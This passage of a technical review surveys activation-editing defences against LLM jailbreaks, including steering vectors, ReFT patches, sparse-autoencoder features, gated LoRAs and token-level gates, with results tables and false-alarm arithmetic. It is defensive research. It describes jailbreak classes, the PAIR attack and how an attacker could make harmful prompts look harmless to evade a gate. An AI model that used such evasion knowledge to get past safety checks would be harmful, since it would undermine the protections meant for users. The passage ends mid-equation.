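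A developer can also build the vector from the jailbreak they want to block. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) averaged the difference in activations between jailbroken and plain versions of harmful requests, measured at the end of the instruction. This gave one vector for each class of jailbreak, such as role-play or instructions about the style of the answer. They subtracted the vector at a middle layer, at every token, to counteract the jailbreak.

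They tested four chat models on jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, with 20 examples from each class, so the attack success rate (ASR) without a patch was 100%. A vector made from one class also stopped most jailbreaks from the other classes. Averaged over all classes, the ASR was at most 14% for every vector on every model, and below 1% on all four models for a vector made from style instructions. With random vectors of the same length, the ASR was 57% to 71%, so even disturbing the activations in a random direction stops some attacks. In some of those cases, the model gave a broken answer instead of a refusal.

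This is good for safety, but it counts against Hill's hope of separate repairs, because a patch for one jailbreak also changes how the model responds to many others. The vectors for different classes point in fairly similar directions, with cosines mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, so they may share a component that suppresses refusal. Subtracting any one of them would then counteract that component. All the test prompts were harmful, so we can't tell from the experiment whether subtracting a vector undoes jailbreaks or makes the model refuse everything.

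Lowet and Kurzeja trained steering vectors and LoRAs on a contrast between harmful requests that the model had refused and jailbreaks that had succeeded, but both generalised poorly to new jailbreaks. They give no figures for this early attempt. Ball and colleagues may have got better results because they compared two versions of the same request, so the topic cancelled out. Refused requests and successful jailbreaks may differ in topic and style as well as in whether the model refused, and a vector can pick up those other differences instead. The models and attacks were also different, so finding the cause would require testing both methods on one model.

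### LoReFT

LoReFT replaces the fixed vector with a trained function of the activation. The original paper, *ReFT* (2024), defines it as:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

For a patch of rank r on a model with activations of 4,096 numbers:

- h is the original activation and h′ is the edited one.
- R is a trained matrix with r rows of 4,096 numbers. The rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. They are the directions along which the patch may change the activation, and Rh is the activation's current position along them.
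- W is a trained matrix of the same shape, and b is a list of r trained numbers. Together they compute Wh + b, the new position along those directions.
- Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped. It turns the difference between the new and old positions back into a vector of 4,096 numbers.

Because the rows of R are perpendicular and have length 1, Rh′ equals Wh + b, and the rest of the activation stays the same. At rank 4, R and W have 16,384 numbers each and b has 4, for a total of 32,772. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) counts 4,097 numbers in a steering vector for the same model, including its strength, so the LoReFT patch is about eight times as large.

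LoReFT can solve the two-dimensional problem that the steering vector could not. Let R = (0.6, 0.8), W = (0.6, 4.8) and b = 0. For the jailbreak at (2, 1), Rh is 2.0 and Wh is 6.0. The patch adds 4 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (4.4, 4.2). This raises the score to 6.0, so the model refuses. For the harmless request at (4, 0), Rh and Wh are both 2.4, so the patch does nothing. It also leaves the harmless requests at (1, 0) and (3, 0) unchanged. The patch changes the activation only along the refusal direction, but the size of the change depends on the activation's second number, which distinguishes the jailbreak from the harmless requests.

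Hill prints the formula with W(Rh) where the original has Wh. This is probably a mistake, but it would make the patch weaker. W would be a 4 by 4 matrix, the total would fall to 16,404 numbers, and the new position could depend only on the old position along the same directions. In the example, the patch could use only the refusal scores, which are 2.0 for the jailbreak, 2.4 for the harmless look-alike, and 6.0 or more for plain harmful requests. No linear rule on that score can put the jailbreak and the plain harmful requests at 4 or above while keeping the look-alike below 4.

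A developer trains the patch much like a safety LoRA, except that only R, W and b change. The developer also chooses the layers and tokens to edit. *ReFT* edits a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the extra computation doesn't grow with the prompt's length.

The training data needs to include jailbreaks with safe answers and, to limit over-refusal, harmless prompts with helpful answers. The formula allows a selective patch but doesn't guarantee that training will find one. If the harmless examples don't resemble the jailbreak, a patch that pushes every prompt towards refusal can fit the data as well as a selective one.

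Freezing the weights doesn't protect the refusals a model has already learned, either. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10 harmful examples. With both ReFT and LoRA, harmful prompts soon activated the model's original refusal directions less strongly, and the ASR rose. So if a developer stacks several ReFT edits on one model, as Hill suggests, each new edit needs a safety test, even if it has nothing to do with safety.

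### Command-V, a test of trained patches

In *Command-V*, Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) in effect tested Hill's second stage directly. They trained ReFT patches for two Llama models that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 prompts from WildJailbreak. The prompts included harmful jailbreaks and harmless ones written in the same style.

They used DiReFT, a simpler relative of LoReFT:

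h′ = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

DiReFT doesn't require perpendicular directions and doesn't subtract the old position. The patches had rank 8 and edited only the last token of the prompt, at every other layer. They increased the parameter count by less than 0.04%.

Wang and colleagues also transferred each patch to the other model without further training. They ran both models on 1,030 general prompts and used the recorded activations to fit linear maps between layers at similar relative depths. When the recipient model runs, one map converts its activation into the donor model's format, the donor's patch computes an edit, and a second map converts the edit back. Fitting the maps took about six seconds on a laptop.

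For the ASR in the table, a safety model judged the answers to 2,000 harmful jailbreaks. People checked the answers to 221 harmless prompts in the same style. The over-refusal counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Measure | No patch | Patch trained on this model | Patch from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASR | 36.85% | 28.55% | 20.40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless prompts refused (of 221) | 3 | 5 | 10 |
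| Llama-3.2-3B | ASR | 31.30% | 12.20% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmless prompts refused (of 221) | 7 | 19 | 32 |

The patch worked fairly well on the 3B model, where it stopped about three-fifths of the successful attacks, but on the 8B model it stopped less than a quarter. Mou and colleagues' safety LoRA stopped nearly all the successful WildJailbreak attacks on the same 8B model. The two tests differed, since their model started from a lower ASR and the training data was different. But the gap is large, and it doesn't support the idea that an activation edit repairs jailbreaks better than a safety LoRA.

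Training for longer also made the patches worse. The ASR had been as low as 5.65% on the 3B model and 21.05% on the 8B model earlier in training. These figures come from the test prompts, so a developer who chose a stopping point using separate data might not do as well.

On the 8B model, the patch from the 3B model reduced the ASR more than the model's own patch did, but it also doubled the number of harmless prompts refused. On the 3B model, the transferred patch was worse on both measures. The transfer is still useful because a developer could adapt an existing patch to a new model in minutes.

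These patches covered many kinds of jailbreak at once. Wang and colleagues did not train a patch on a single attack and then check its effect on the others, so the experiment shows that a small activation edit can reduce jailbreaks in general, but not that it can fix one kind in isolation.

#### Training without jailbreaks

After their jailbreak data had failed to generalise, Lowet and Kurzeja trained activation edits on about 18,000 synthetic documents instead. The documents show an AI behaving well in difficult situations, following the principles that Anthropic has published for its Claude models, and they contain no harmful requests or jailbreaks. At each layer, the edit adds a trained vector with a strength that depends on the activation:

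h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Here w and v are trained vectors, b is a trained number and α is the overall strength. When w·h + b is negative, the edit does nothing. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second edit on documents about careful work with no ethical content, and subtracted its effect to remove changes due merely to training on synthetic text.

On Qwen3.5-4B, the resulting edit raised the share of multi-turn attacks the model withstood by about 30 percentage points, more than three times the gain from the refusal direction. Over-refusal rose by a similar amount with the edit and the refusal direction. The same recipe worked about as well with LoRA. The activation and LoRA versions both provide broad safety training, which Hill assigns to the first stage, so whether a change is broad or narrow does not depend only on whether it modifies weights or activations.

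### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a developer a longer list of directions to choose from. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations out of a large dictionary of features:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a list z of feature strengths, and σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Each Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 numbers, and one public SAE for the model has about 131,000 features. Only a small number are active for any token. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as legal language or a type of computer code.

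The simplest SAE patch strengthens one feature linked to refusal. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, which then refused 95% of unsafe prompts from XSTest, 93% from a mixed set, and a smaller share from WildGuard. Steering with a random feature brought refusals of both safe and unsafe prompts close to zero, so the choice of feature matters a lot.

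#### How CC-Delta selects features

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, choose features by comparing the same request with and without a jailbreak. Their method, CC-Delta, works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of prompts, each with a plain harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak template. They used 2,020 pairs from five templates.
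2. Run the model on both prompts and look only at the tokens of the request itself, which appear in both. Average each feature over those tokens and subtract the jailbroken value from the plain one.
3. Discard features that change in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect the format of the template. Use a statistical test to keep features that shift consistently in one direction.
4. Rank the remaining features by the size of their typical shift relative to its variation, and keep the top n.
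5. At one middle layer, add the average shift of those features, multiplied by a strength α, while the model runs.

The method does not require any harmful or safe answers from the model. Effective patches usually involved tens to hundreds of features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 25 features were all weaker inside a jailbreak, and 19 never became active there, so the patch mainly restores signals that the jailbreak had suppressed. It is often unclear what those signals are. The top feature's description concerns legal limits on free speech, while others mention musicians and health drinks.

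CC-Delta is selective when it chooses features, but the finished patch is a fixed steering vector. Let Δ be the list of average shifts, and let m be a list with 1 for each selected feature and 0 for the others. CC-Delta changes z to z + α(m ⊙ Δ), where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, then decodes the result and adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, h − ĥ. The decoder is linear apart from the constant b_dec, so everything that depends on the prompt cancels:

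h′ = h + αW_dec(m ⊙ Δ)

A developer can compute the last term once and run the patch without the SAE. But the patch then shifts the activations by the same amount on every prompt, and it has the same limitation as the vector in the two-dimensional example.

#### Results on four models

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on 12 template and rewriting attacks, seven of which they left out when building the patch. They compared it with a dense steering vector, made from the same pairs without an SAE, and with two trained defences. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a LoRA to give safe answers while an optimiser disturbs the activations to provoke harmful answers. Circuit breakers use a LoRA to disrupt the activations behind harmful answers. Both trained defences had about twice as much training data as CC-Delta.

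The table gives safety, then utility, both out of 100. Safety is 100 minus an average harmfulness score, so it is not the ASR. Utility is the average of MMLU, IFEval (a test of instruction following), and a fluency score. For CC-Delta and dense steering, the table shows the safest setting at which no utility measure fell by more than 10 points.

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Dense steering | LAT | Circuit breakers |
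|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 60.4 / 70.5 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 83.2 / 34.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 87.4 / 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.3 / 84.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 57.3 / 80.8 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 86.2 / 50.7 |

CC-Delta clearly beat dense steering on Llama and Qwen, and the two methods were close on the Gemma models. On attacks left out of training, CC-Delta gave a better trade-off than dense steering on all four models. Its careful selection of features seems to be responsible. When Assogba and colleagues removed both token matching and the statistical filter on Llama, the patch made the model safe only by ruining its usefulness.

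CC-Delta compares less favourably with trained defences. On Qwen, LAT was both safer and more useful. On Llama, circuit breakers were as safe as CC-Delta and did not reduce utility, although LAT did great damage there. The utility scores are also unfair to circuit breakers, because fluency is measured on answers to harmful requests, and circuit breakers garble those answers by design. On Qwen, circuit breakers raised safety by 32.9 points and lost 3.2 points on IFEval and 1.1 on MMLU, while CC-Delta raised safety by 17.1 points and lost 7.4 on IFEval.

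CC-Delta's main advantage is that a developer can adjust its strength without retraining. At maximum strength, it reached a safety score of about 99 on every model, but utility fell to between 22 and 37, and most answers were no longer fluent.

It also helped less against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt up to 20 times in response to the target's answers. With the 10-point limit on losses, safety on the four models rose from 17–22 to 25–36. With a 25-point limit, it reached 34–68, compared with 18–48 for dense steering. PAIR uses the model's answers but no information about the patch, so an attack adapted to the patch could succeed more often.

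#### Choosing features for each prompt

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that strengthening refusal is not enough if the features behind the harmful answer remain active. They wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks and found that earlier SAE methods often failed to make the model refuse them. Some of those methods seemed to work only because the model produced broken text.

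Ding and colleagues let the model begin its answer without a patch and find the features that contribute most to that opening. They then restart the answer with those features set to zero, and strengthen a fixed set of refusal features for the first few tokens. They found the refusal features by comparing 16 example refusals with neutral answers and with the model's own answers to harmful prompts. Because the features set to zero differ from prompt to prompt, the patch does not reduce to a fixed vector.

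REINS substantially reduced harmful answers on the disguised requests and on three standard benchmarks. But the two Qwen models in the tests were base models, without the usual chat and safety training, so the results don't show how much REINS would add after a safety LoRA. REINS also needs the start of an extra answer for every prompt it treats. Although it picks its targets very precisely, it can't detect whether the answer it suppresses is harmful. On a harmless prompt, it would set the features behind a good answer to zero, so Ding and colleagues add a gate that applies REINS only to prompts it classifies as high-risk.

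## Deciding which prompts trigger the intervention

An activation patch that runs on every prompt also pushes harmless prompts towards refusal. When Sheng, Shen and colleagues (*AlphaSteer*, 2025) added a refusal vector to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on every prompt, the model's compliance rate on XSTest fell from 92.4% to 4.0%.

No single steering strength suits every prompt. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2025) measured where different types of jailbreak lie along the refusal direction in three chat models. The further a jailbreak lay from the refused requests, the more steering it took to make the model refuse it, and the relationship was nearly linear. A fixed vector strong enough for the hardest jailbreaks is therefore stronger than necessary for the rest. Setting the strength by this distance alone would also steer some harmless prompts, because they lie as far away as jailbreaks do.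 A gate therefore needs another measurement that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Switching a steering vector on and off

Conditional activation steering (CAST), from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, uses one vector to detect harmful prompts and another to make the model refuse. At a chosen layer, it compares the activation h with a condition vector c. If the comparison passes a threshold θ, it adds a refusal vector v, multiplied by a strength α, at a set of layers:

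h′ = h + f(s) · αv, where f(s) is 1 if s > θ and 0 otherwise

Apart from a small nonlinear adjustment, s is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between h and c. It measures how closely the activation aligns with c, but not whether it points in the same direction as c or the opposite one.

To build the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with an ordinary instruction. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, centred the results, and took the direction of greatest variation. They built the refusal vector from harmless instructions followed by the opening of either a refusal or a helpful answer.

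A search then picks the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold. It maximises the F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms. For Hermes 2 Pro, the best gate opened at layer 7 when the similarity was *below* 0.048. The similarity therefore doesn't measure how harmful a prompt is, even though the researchers call c the "harmful" condition vector. Kasliwal and colleagues, who used CAST as a baseline, searched only the first 15 layers, or the first half of shallower models. They checked the condition only while the model processed the prompt, which keeps the extra computation small.

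Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on the harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on the harmless ones. For a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rates rose from 45.8% to 90.7% and from 0% to 2.2%. Adding the refusal vector without a gate made the models refuse both kinds of prompt more often. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of activation edits, makes the same comparison, keeping the vector and strength fixed and changing only the gate. It also chooses the gate's settings by F1 score.

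These prompts were easy to tell apart because the harmless ones were everyday instructions and the harmful ones were direct requests. On other kinds of prompt, the gate can open when it should stay closed, or stay closed when it should open. Sheng and colleagues found that it opened on maths problems, and the steered model scored 0% on both GSM8K (grade-school maths) and MATH (competition maths). In the toxicity experiments in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), the gate often stayed closed on Gemma-2-2B, so even a stronger vector did little to reduce toxicity.

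A developer can also combine conditions, for example by making the model refuse if a prompt concerns hate speech or asks for legal advice. Each condition has its own vector, layer and threshold. This is close to the modularity Hill hoped for, but Lee and colleagues found that rules that add refusals could conflict with rules that remove them.

### Varying the strength

AdaSteer sets the strength of the push from two measurements of the activation. Zhao and colleagues compute two directions at each layer:

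- d_R is the average activation on harmful requests the model refused, minus the average on harmful requests it answered. They call it the rejection direction.
- d_H is the average activation on harmless requests the model answered, minus the average on harmful requests it answered. They call it the harmfulness direction, although it points towards harmless requests.

The model answered both sets of requests used to derive d_H, so this direction should reflect whether a request is harmful rather than whether the model refuses it.

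Let μ be the average activation on the harmful requests that the model answered. AdaSteer measures an activation's position along each direction, and a straight-line formula turns each position into a strength:

λ_R = w_R · [(h − μ)·d_R] + b_R

λ_H = w_H · [(h − μ)·d_H] + b_H

To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues steered harmful requests that the model had answered and recorded how much strength each one needed before the model refused. For the second, they used harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model had wrongly refused, and recorded the strength needed to make it answer. They then adjusted both lines using a small set of jailbreaks, with no overlap with the test data. The edit is:

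h′ = h + λ_R d_R + λ_H v_H, where v_H = d_R(d_R·d_H)

The vector v_H is a multiple of d_R, so both terms move the activation along the same line. AdaSteer therefore measures the activation along two directions but changes it along only one. On a prompt that looks harmless, the second term can cancel the first. The LoReFT patch in the two-dimensional example worked in a similar way.

Zhao and colleagues tested AdaSteer against seven types of attack, with CAST as one of the baselines. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs), calculated from their published defence rates. It also gives the share of harmless prompts that the model did not fully answer, averaged over two over-refusal tests.

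| Model | Measure | No patch | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASR | 55.4% | 36.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless prompts not fully answered | 5.6% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASR | 58.6% | 58.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless prompts not fully answered | 5.0% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ASR | 69.7% | 65.9% | 14.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmless prompts not fully answered | 13.8% | 18.1% | 7.2% |

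The first ASR in the table is the average of the seven separate results, because the average Zhao and colleagues report for that model doesn't match those results.

AdaSteer stopped most of the attacks on all three models, and two of the models also became more willing to answer harmless prompts. CAST helped on Llama but hardly at all on the other two, and it stopped none of the attacks that disguise a request with a cipher. Its gate may not have recognised these prompts as harmful, or its refusal vector may have been too weak; the results don't show which. They do show that a gate can work well on plain harmful requests and still be of little use against jailbreaks.

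### Leaving harmless activations alone

AdaSteer has no rule that keeps harmless activations where they are. Sheng and colleagues start from that requirement. In AlphaSteer, a matrix Δ computes the edit from the activation, and λ sets its overall strength:

h′ = h + λΔh

Let H_b be a matrix whose columns are the activations of many harmless prompts. The edit leaves all of them unchanged if ΔH_b = 0. A matrix with this property can be built as follows:

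1. Find the directions that the harmless activations don't use. These are the eigenvectors x of H_bH_bᵀ with eigenvalue zero. For such an x, |H_bᵀx|² = xᵀH_bH_bᵀx = 0, so x is perpendicular to every harmless activation. Together, these directions form the null space.
2. Make these directions the columns of a matrix U, and let P = UUᵀ. Multiplying an activation by P keeps only the part that lies in the null space, so PH_b = 0.
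3. Let Δ = MP. Then ΔH_b = MPH_b = 0 for any matrix M.
4. Choose M so that Δh is close to a refusal vector r when h comes from a harmful prompt. This is a regression problem with an exact solution, so it needs no gradual training.

Since the target is the same vector r for every harmful prompt, the regression gives a matrix of the form Δ = ruᵀ, where u is a vector in the null space. The edit simplifies to:

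h′ = h + λ(u·h)r

AlphaSteer is thus a steering vector whose strength depends on a single measurement, u·h. The measurement is zero for the harmless prompts in H_b and, if the regression fits well, close to one for the harmful prompts.

In the two-dimensional example, the harmless requests had activations (1, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). The second coordinate is 0 in all of them, so u = (0, 1). With r = (3, 4) and λ = 0.4, the jailbreak at (2, 1) moves to (3.2, 2.6). Its refusal score reaches 4.0, so the model refuses. The harmless requests don't move, including the one at (4, 0) that resembled a harmful request.

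In practice, activations from a large and varied set of harmless prompts have some component along almost every direction, so few eigenvalues, if any, are exactly zero. Developers instead treat directions with very small eigenvalues as unused, which means the intervention moves harmless activations slightly. Treating more directions as unused makes jailbreaks easier to distinguish but moves harmless activations further.

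The proof also covers only harmless prompts whose activations resemble those in H_b. A harmless prompt of a new kind could have a large component along u, and the patch would push it towards refusal. The patch does not push a jailbreak towards refusal if the jailbreak's activation uses only the directions that harmless prompts use. An attacker who knows about the patch can therefore aim to make a harmful prompt's activation look like a harmless one's.

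*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2026) applies the same constraint to models that take both images and text. Under the strongest image attack on MiniGPT-4, the attack success rate was 7.32%, compared with 9.09% for ASTRA, an earlier steering method that also adapts to the input. The improvement was similarly small on two other models. The constraint makes the effect on harmless prompts easier to analyse, but it adds little protection over the best existing steering method.

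### A gate on the safety LoRA

The methods so far all put the gate on a change to the activations. *CLEAR* (2026) puts it on a safety LoRA. For a prompt x, each adapted weight matrix becomes:

W + g(x)ΔW

Here ΔW is the LoRA update and g(x) is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the model behaves as it did before safety training, and at 1 the full update applies. The model processes each prompt twice:

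1. It runs on the prompt with the LoRA off.
2. The gate averages the activations of the prompt's tokens over three middle and late layers. A small network with two layers turns this average into g(x).
3. The model runs again with the LoRA scaled by g(x). The same value applies to every adapted matrix and to the whole answer.

The gate has about 0.66 million trainable parameters for Gemma-2-2B and about 2.1 million for Llama-3-8B, calculated from the models' dimensions. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, has 8 billion parameters.

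#### Training the gate and the adapter

CLEAR trains the gate and the LoRA together on about 262,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, roughly half of them harmful. Both halves include plain requests and requests written like jailbreaks. The loss has four parts, and all but the language-model loss have adjustable weights.

- The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy. It is low when g is near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones. Prompts in the style of a jailbreak count for more, because they are more likely to confuse the gate.
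- The pair loss compares a harmful prompt u with a harmless prompt s from the same batch. It equals max(0, m − (g_u − g_s)), so it is zero once the harmful prompt scores higher by at least the margin m. With m = 0.7, scores of 0.6 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.3. Pairs with the scores close together or in the wrong order get more weight.
- The language-model loss trains the LoRA to give safe answers, using harmful prompts only.
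- A penalty on the size of ΔW discourages large updates.

The pair loss matters because g directly sets the strength of the LoRA, so harmful prompts must score well above harmless ones. Training a Gemma gate with the classification loss alone raised over-refusal on XSTest from 9.6% to 14.4% and the ASR from 0% to 3.25%.

The LoRA is never trained to answer harmless prompts, so if the gate opens for one by mistake, the model may refuse it, much like the models that Kasliwal and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts.

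#### Results

The developers compared CLEAR with full fine-tuning and with an always-on LoRA of the same rank. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests with its own trained judge.

| Model | Training | HarmBench ASR | Safe XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 32.25% | 2.8% | 75.06% | 66.76% |
| Llama-3-8B | Full fine-tuning | 2.00% | 10.8% | 66.34% | 63.86% |
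| Llama-3-8B | Always-on LoRA | 0.00% | 6.4% | 66.72% | 64.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | CLEAR | 0.50% | 4.8% | 73.46% | 63.62% |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 9.50% | 4.8% | 46.47% | 56.68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Full fine-tuning | 0.00% | 5.2% | 38.06% | 55.48% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Always-on LoRA | 1.00% | 4.4% | 38.21% | 54.52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | CLEAR | 0.00% | 9.6% | 41.62% | 55.40% |

On Llama, CLEAR nearly eliminated harmful answers and scored about 7 points higher on GSM8K than either always-on method. Its advantage elsewhere was small or absent. It had the lowest MMLU score of the four Llama models, and the number of XSTest's 250 safe prompts it refused differed from the always-on LoRA's by only four. On Gemma, it refused about twice as many safe prompts as the always-on LoRA.

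The gate also opened on some harmless prompts. CLEAR scored 3 points lower than the untrained model on MMLU with Llama and nearly 5 points lower on GSM8K with Gemma. The scores would have matched if the gate had output zero on every exam question and maths problem.

The gate's contribution to the lead on GSM8K is less clear. The always-on LoRA was trained at a learning rate of 0.0003, 30 times the rate that Mou and colleagues used on Llama with almost no loss in competition maths. A baseline trained at a lower rate might have closed much of the gap. The developers also report no test of CLEAR's own LoRA with g fixed at 1, which would isolate the effect of the gate. An always-on model trained with circuit breakers scored 76.35% on GSM8K, slightly better than the original Llama, but its ASR was 15.5%, much higher than CLEAR's.

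The HarmBench test mainly measures broad refusal, since the developers describe sending the benchmark's requests to the model without jailbreaks. Their one adaptive attack altered the activations directly, so they have not tested whether an attacker can find prompts that avoid triggering the intervention.

The gate separated harmful prompts from harmless ones better on larger models. On Qwen2.5 models, the probability that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one rose from 78% at 0.5 billion weights to 96% at 7 billion. The average scores were still close, differing by 0.09 on the smallest model and 0.24 on the largest. Even so, the smallest model's ASR fell from 22.5% to 0.25%, and its GSM8K score rose slightly. With such a small gap, the LoRA must have run at similar strength on many harmful and harmless prompts, so selectivity may not be the main reason the smallest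 model kept its abilities. Alternatively, the gate may distinguish harmful requests from maths problems more easily than from the harmless prompts used in these averages.

#### Gating the broad part

Hill's proposal merges the LoRA into the weights, so the LoRA is active for every prompt and only the later patches could be made conditional on the prompt. CLEAR makes the LoRA part of the defence conditional.

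When CLEAR's gate misses a harmful prompt, the model has only the safety training it had before the LoRA. In Hill's design, a missed prompt doesn't trigger the patch, but the safety LoRA still applies. This adds protection, but it also exposes every harmless prompt to the LoRA's side effects.

CLEAR also tests an order closer to Hill's, adding a gated LoRA to an Alpaca-7B model that already had always-on safety training. The ASR fell from 22.5% to 0.5%, but over-refusal rose from 2.0% to 9.2%. A second stage can therefore make a model refuse noticeably more harmless requests even when it is gated.

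### Deciding again at every token

CLEAR sets g(x) before the model writes the first word of its answer. This can be too early, because the same request may lead to a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in another. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate for vision-language models that checks the answer as the model writes it.

At each token, a linear classifier uses the final layer's last activation to estimate the probability that the answer is about to become harmful. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, a safety LoRA in the middle five layers switches on for the next eight tokens. Another estimate above 0.8 restarts the count. The LoRA can't affect the current token because the model has already computed that token's probabilities by the time the classifier produces its estimate.

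Ma and colleagues trained the classifier on harmful answers labeled at the point just before each became harmful. They then trained the LoRA to continue from that point by briefly changing course and then answering safely. This LoRA learns to correct an answer that is turning harmful, whereas CLEAR's learns to answer safely from the start.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the classifier responds to the answer and not just the request by giving it pairs of answer openings to the same prompts. One opening in each pair refused or redirected the request, and the other agreed to help. The classifier caught 92.0% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of the openings it flagged were unsafe.

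The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The safety score averages five benchmarks, including XSTest, and the general score averages three tests of image understanding and reasoning.

| Setting | Safety | General ability | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No LoRA | 86.56 | 67.85 | 90.50 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 | 90.50 |
| Same LoRA, always on | 89.41 | 60.44 | 81.33 |

This is better evidence for gating than CLEAR's comparison, because both settings use the same LoRA. The gate preserved nearly all of the model's general ability and kept most of the safety gain. The always-on LoRA also reduced general ability in the three other models that Ma and colleagues tested, while SafeRI reduced it by at most 1.5 points.

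The method is sensitive to its settings, however. Shortening the window from 8 tokens to 4 lowered the general score to 65.00, and lengthening it to 12 eliminated the safety gain. On a five-benchmark average, a threshold of 0.7 left the model slightly worse than with no LoRA, while 0.8 improved it. Ma and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, so a developer should expect somewhat smaller gains on new prompts.

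SafeRI also did little against PAIR, which rewrites a prompt in response to the model's answers. The ASR after ten attempts fell only from 25.31% to 24.06%. Checking every token also slowed the model. On 20 harmful examples, the average answer took 8.9 seconds instead of 7.5, even though SafeRI's answers were shorter.

### False alarms when harmful prompts are rare

On two of the safety benchmarks, between 3.87% and 7.95% of SafeRI's first activations happened while the answer was harmless. Ma and colleagues note that their safety benchmarks consist mostly of risky requests. In ordinary use, where most requests are harmless, false alarms would make up a much larger share of first activations.

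Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and that a gate catches every harmful prompt but also opens on 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless. The gate opens on all 100 harmful prompts and on 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of the prompts that trigger it are harmless. In general, if a share p of prompts is harmful, and the gate opens on a share d of harmful prompts and a share f of harmless ones, then:

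share of triggering prompts that are harmful = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 98% of the prompts that triggered the same gate would be harmful. Lee and colleagues chose CAST's threshold on a balanced set like this. The threshold with the best F1 score on such a set is likely to be too loose for ordinary traffic.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for even half of the prompts that trigger the intervention to be harmful. XSTest can't measure a rate that low, since a single error among its 250 safe prompts is 0.4%. A developer would need thousands of harmless prompts to measure it, preferably drawn from real use.

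A gate can still be useful when a high share of its triggers are false alarms. In the example, 98% of harmless prompts never trigger the intervention, and with a mild patch the model might still answer many of the rest. But the tradeoff is worse when the patch is applied after safety fine-tuning. If a safety LoRA already makes the model refuse 95 of the 100 harmful prompts, the patch can stop at most five more, while its gate still opens on 1,998 harmless ones.

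False alarms accumulate when a model has several gated patches. If ten patches each have a 2% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, at least one gate opens on 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of harmless prompts. The rate would be lower if the gates tended to err on the same prompts. A developer who adds a patch for each new jailbreak therefore has to measure false alarms for the whole set, even if each gate looks accurate on its own.

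## How a LoRA update changes the activations a patch acts on

Small weight updates and small activation edits have nearly the same effect on a layer, although Hill assigns them different roles. A patch may therefore only repeat what the safety LoRA has already done. The LoRA also changes the activations, so a patch built before it may not suit the fine-tuned model.

### Small changes to weights and activations

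Suppose a layer just multiplies an activation h by a matrix W. Adding Δh to the activation changes the output by WΔh, and adding ΔW to the weights changes it by (ΔW)h. For a given prompt, the two edits produce the same output if WΔh = (ΔW)h.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, make the same comparison for the feed-forward block in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models:

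m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

output = W_d m

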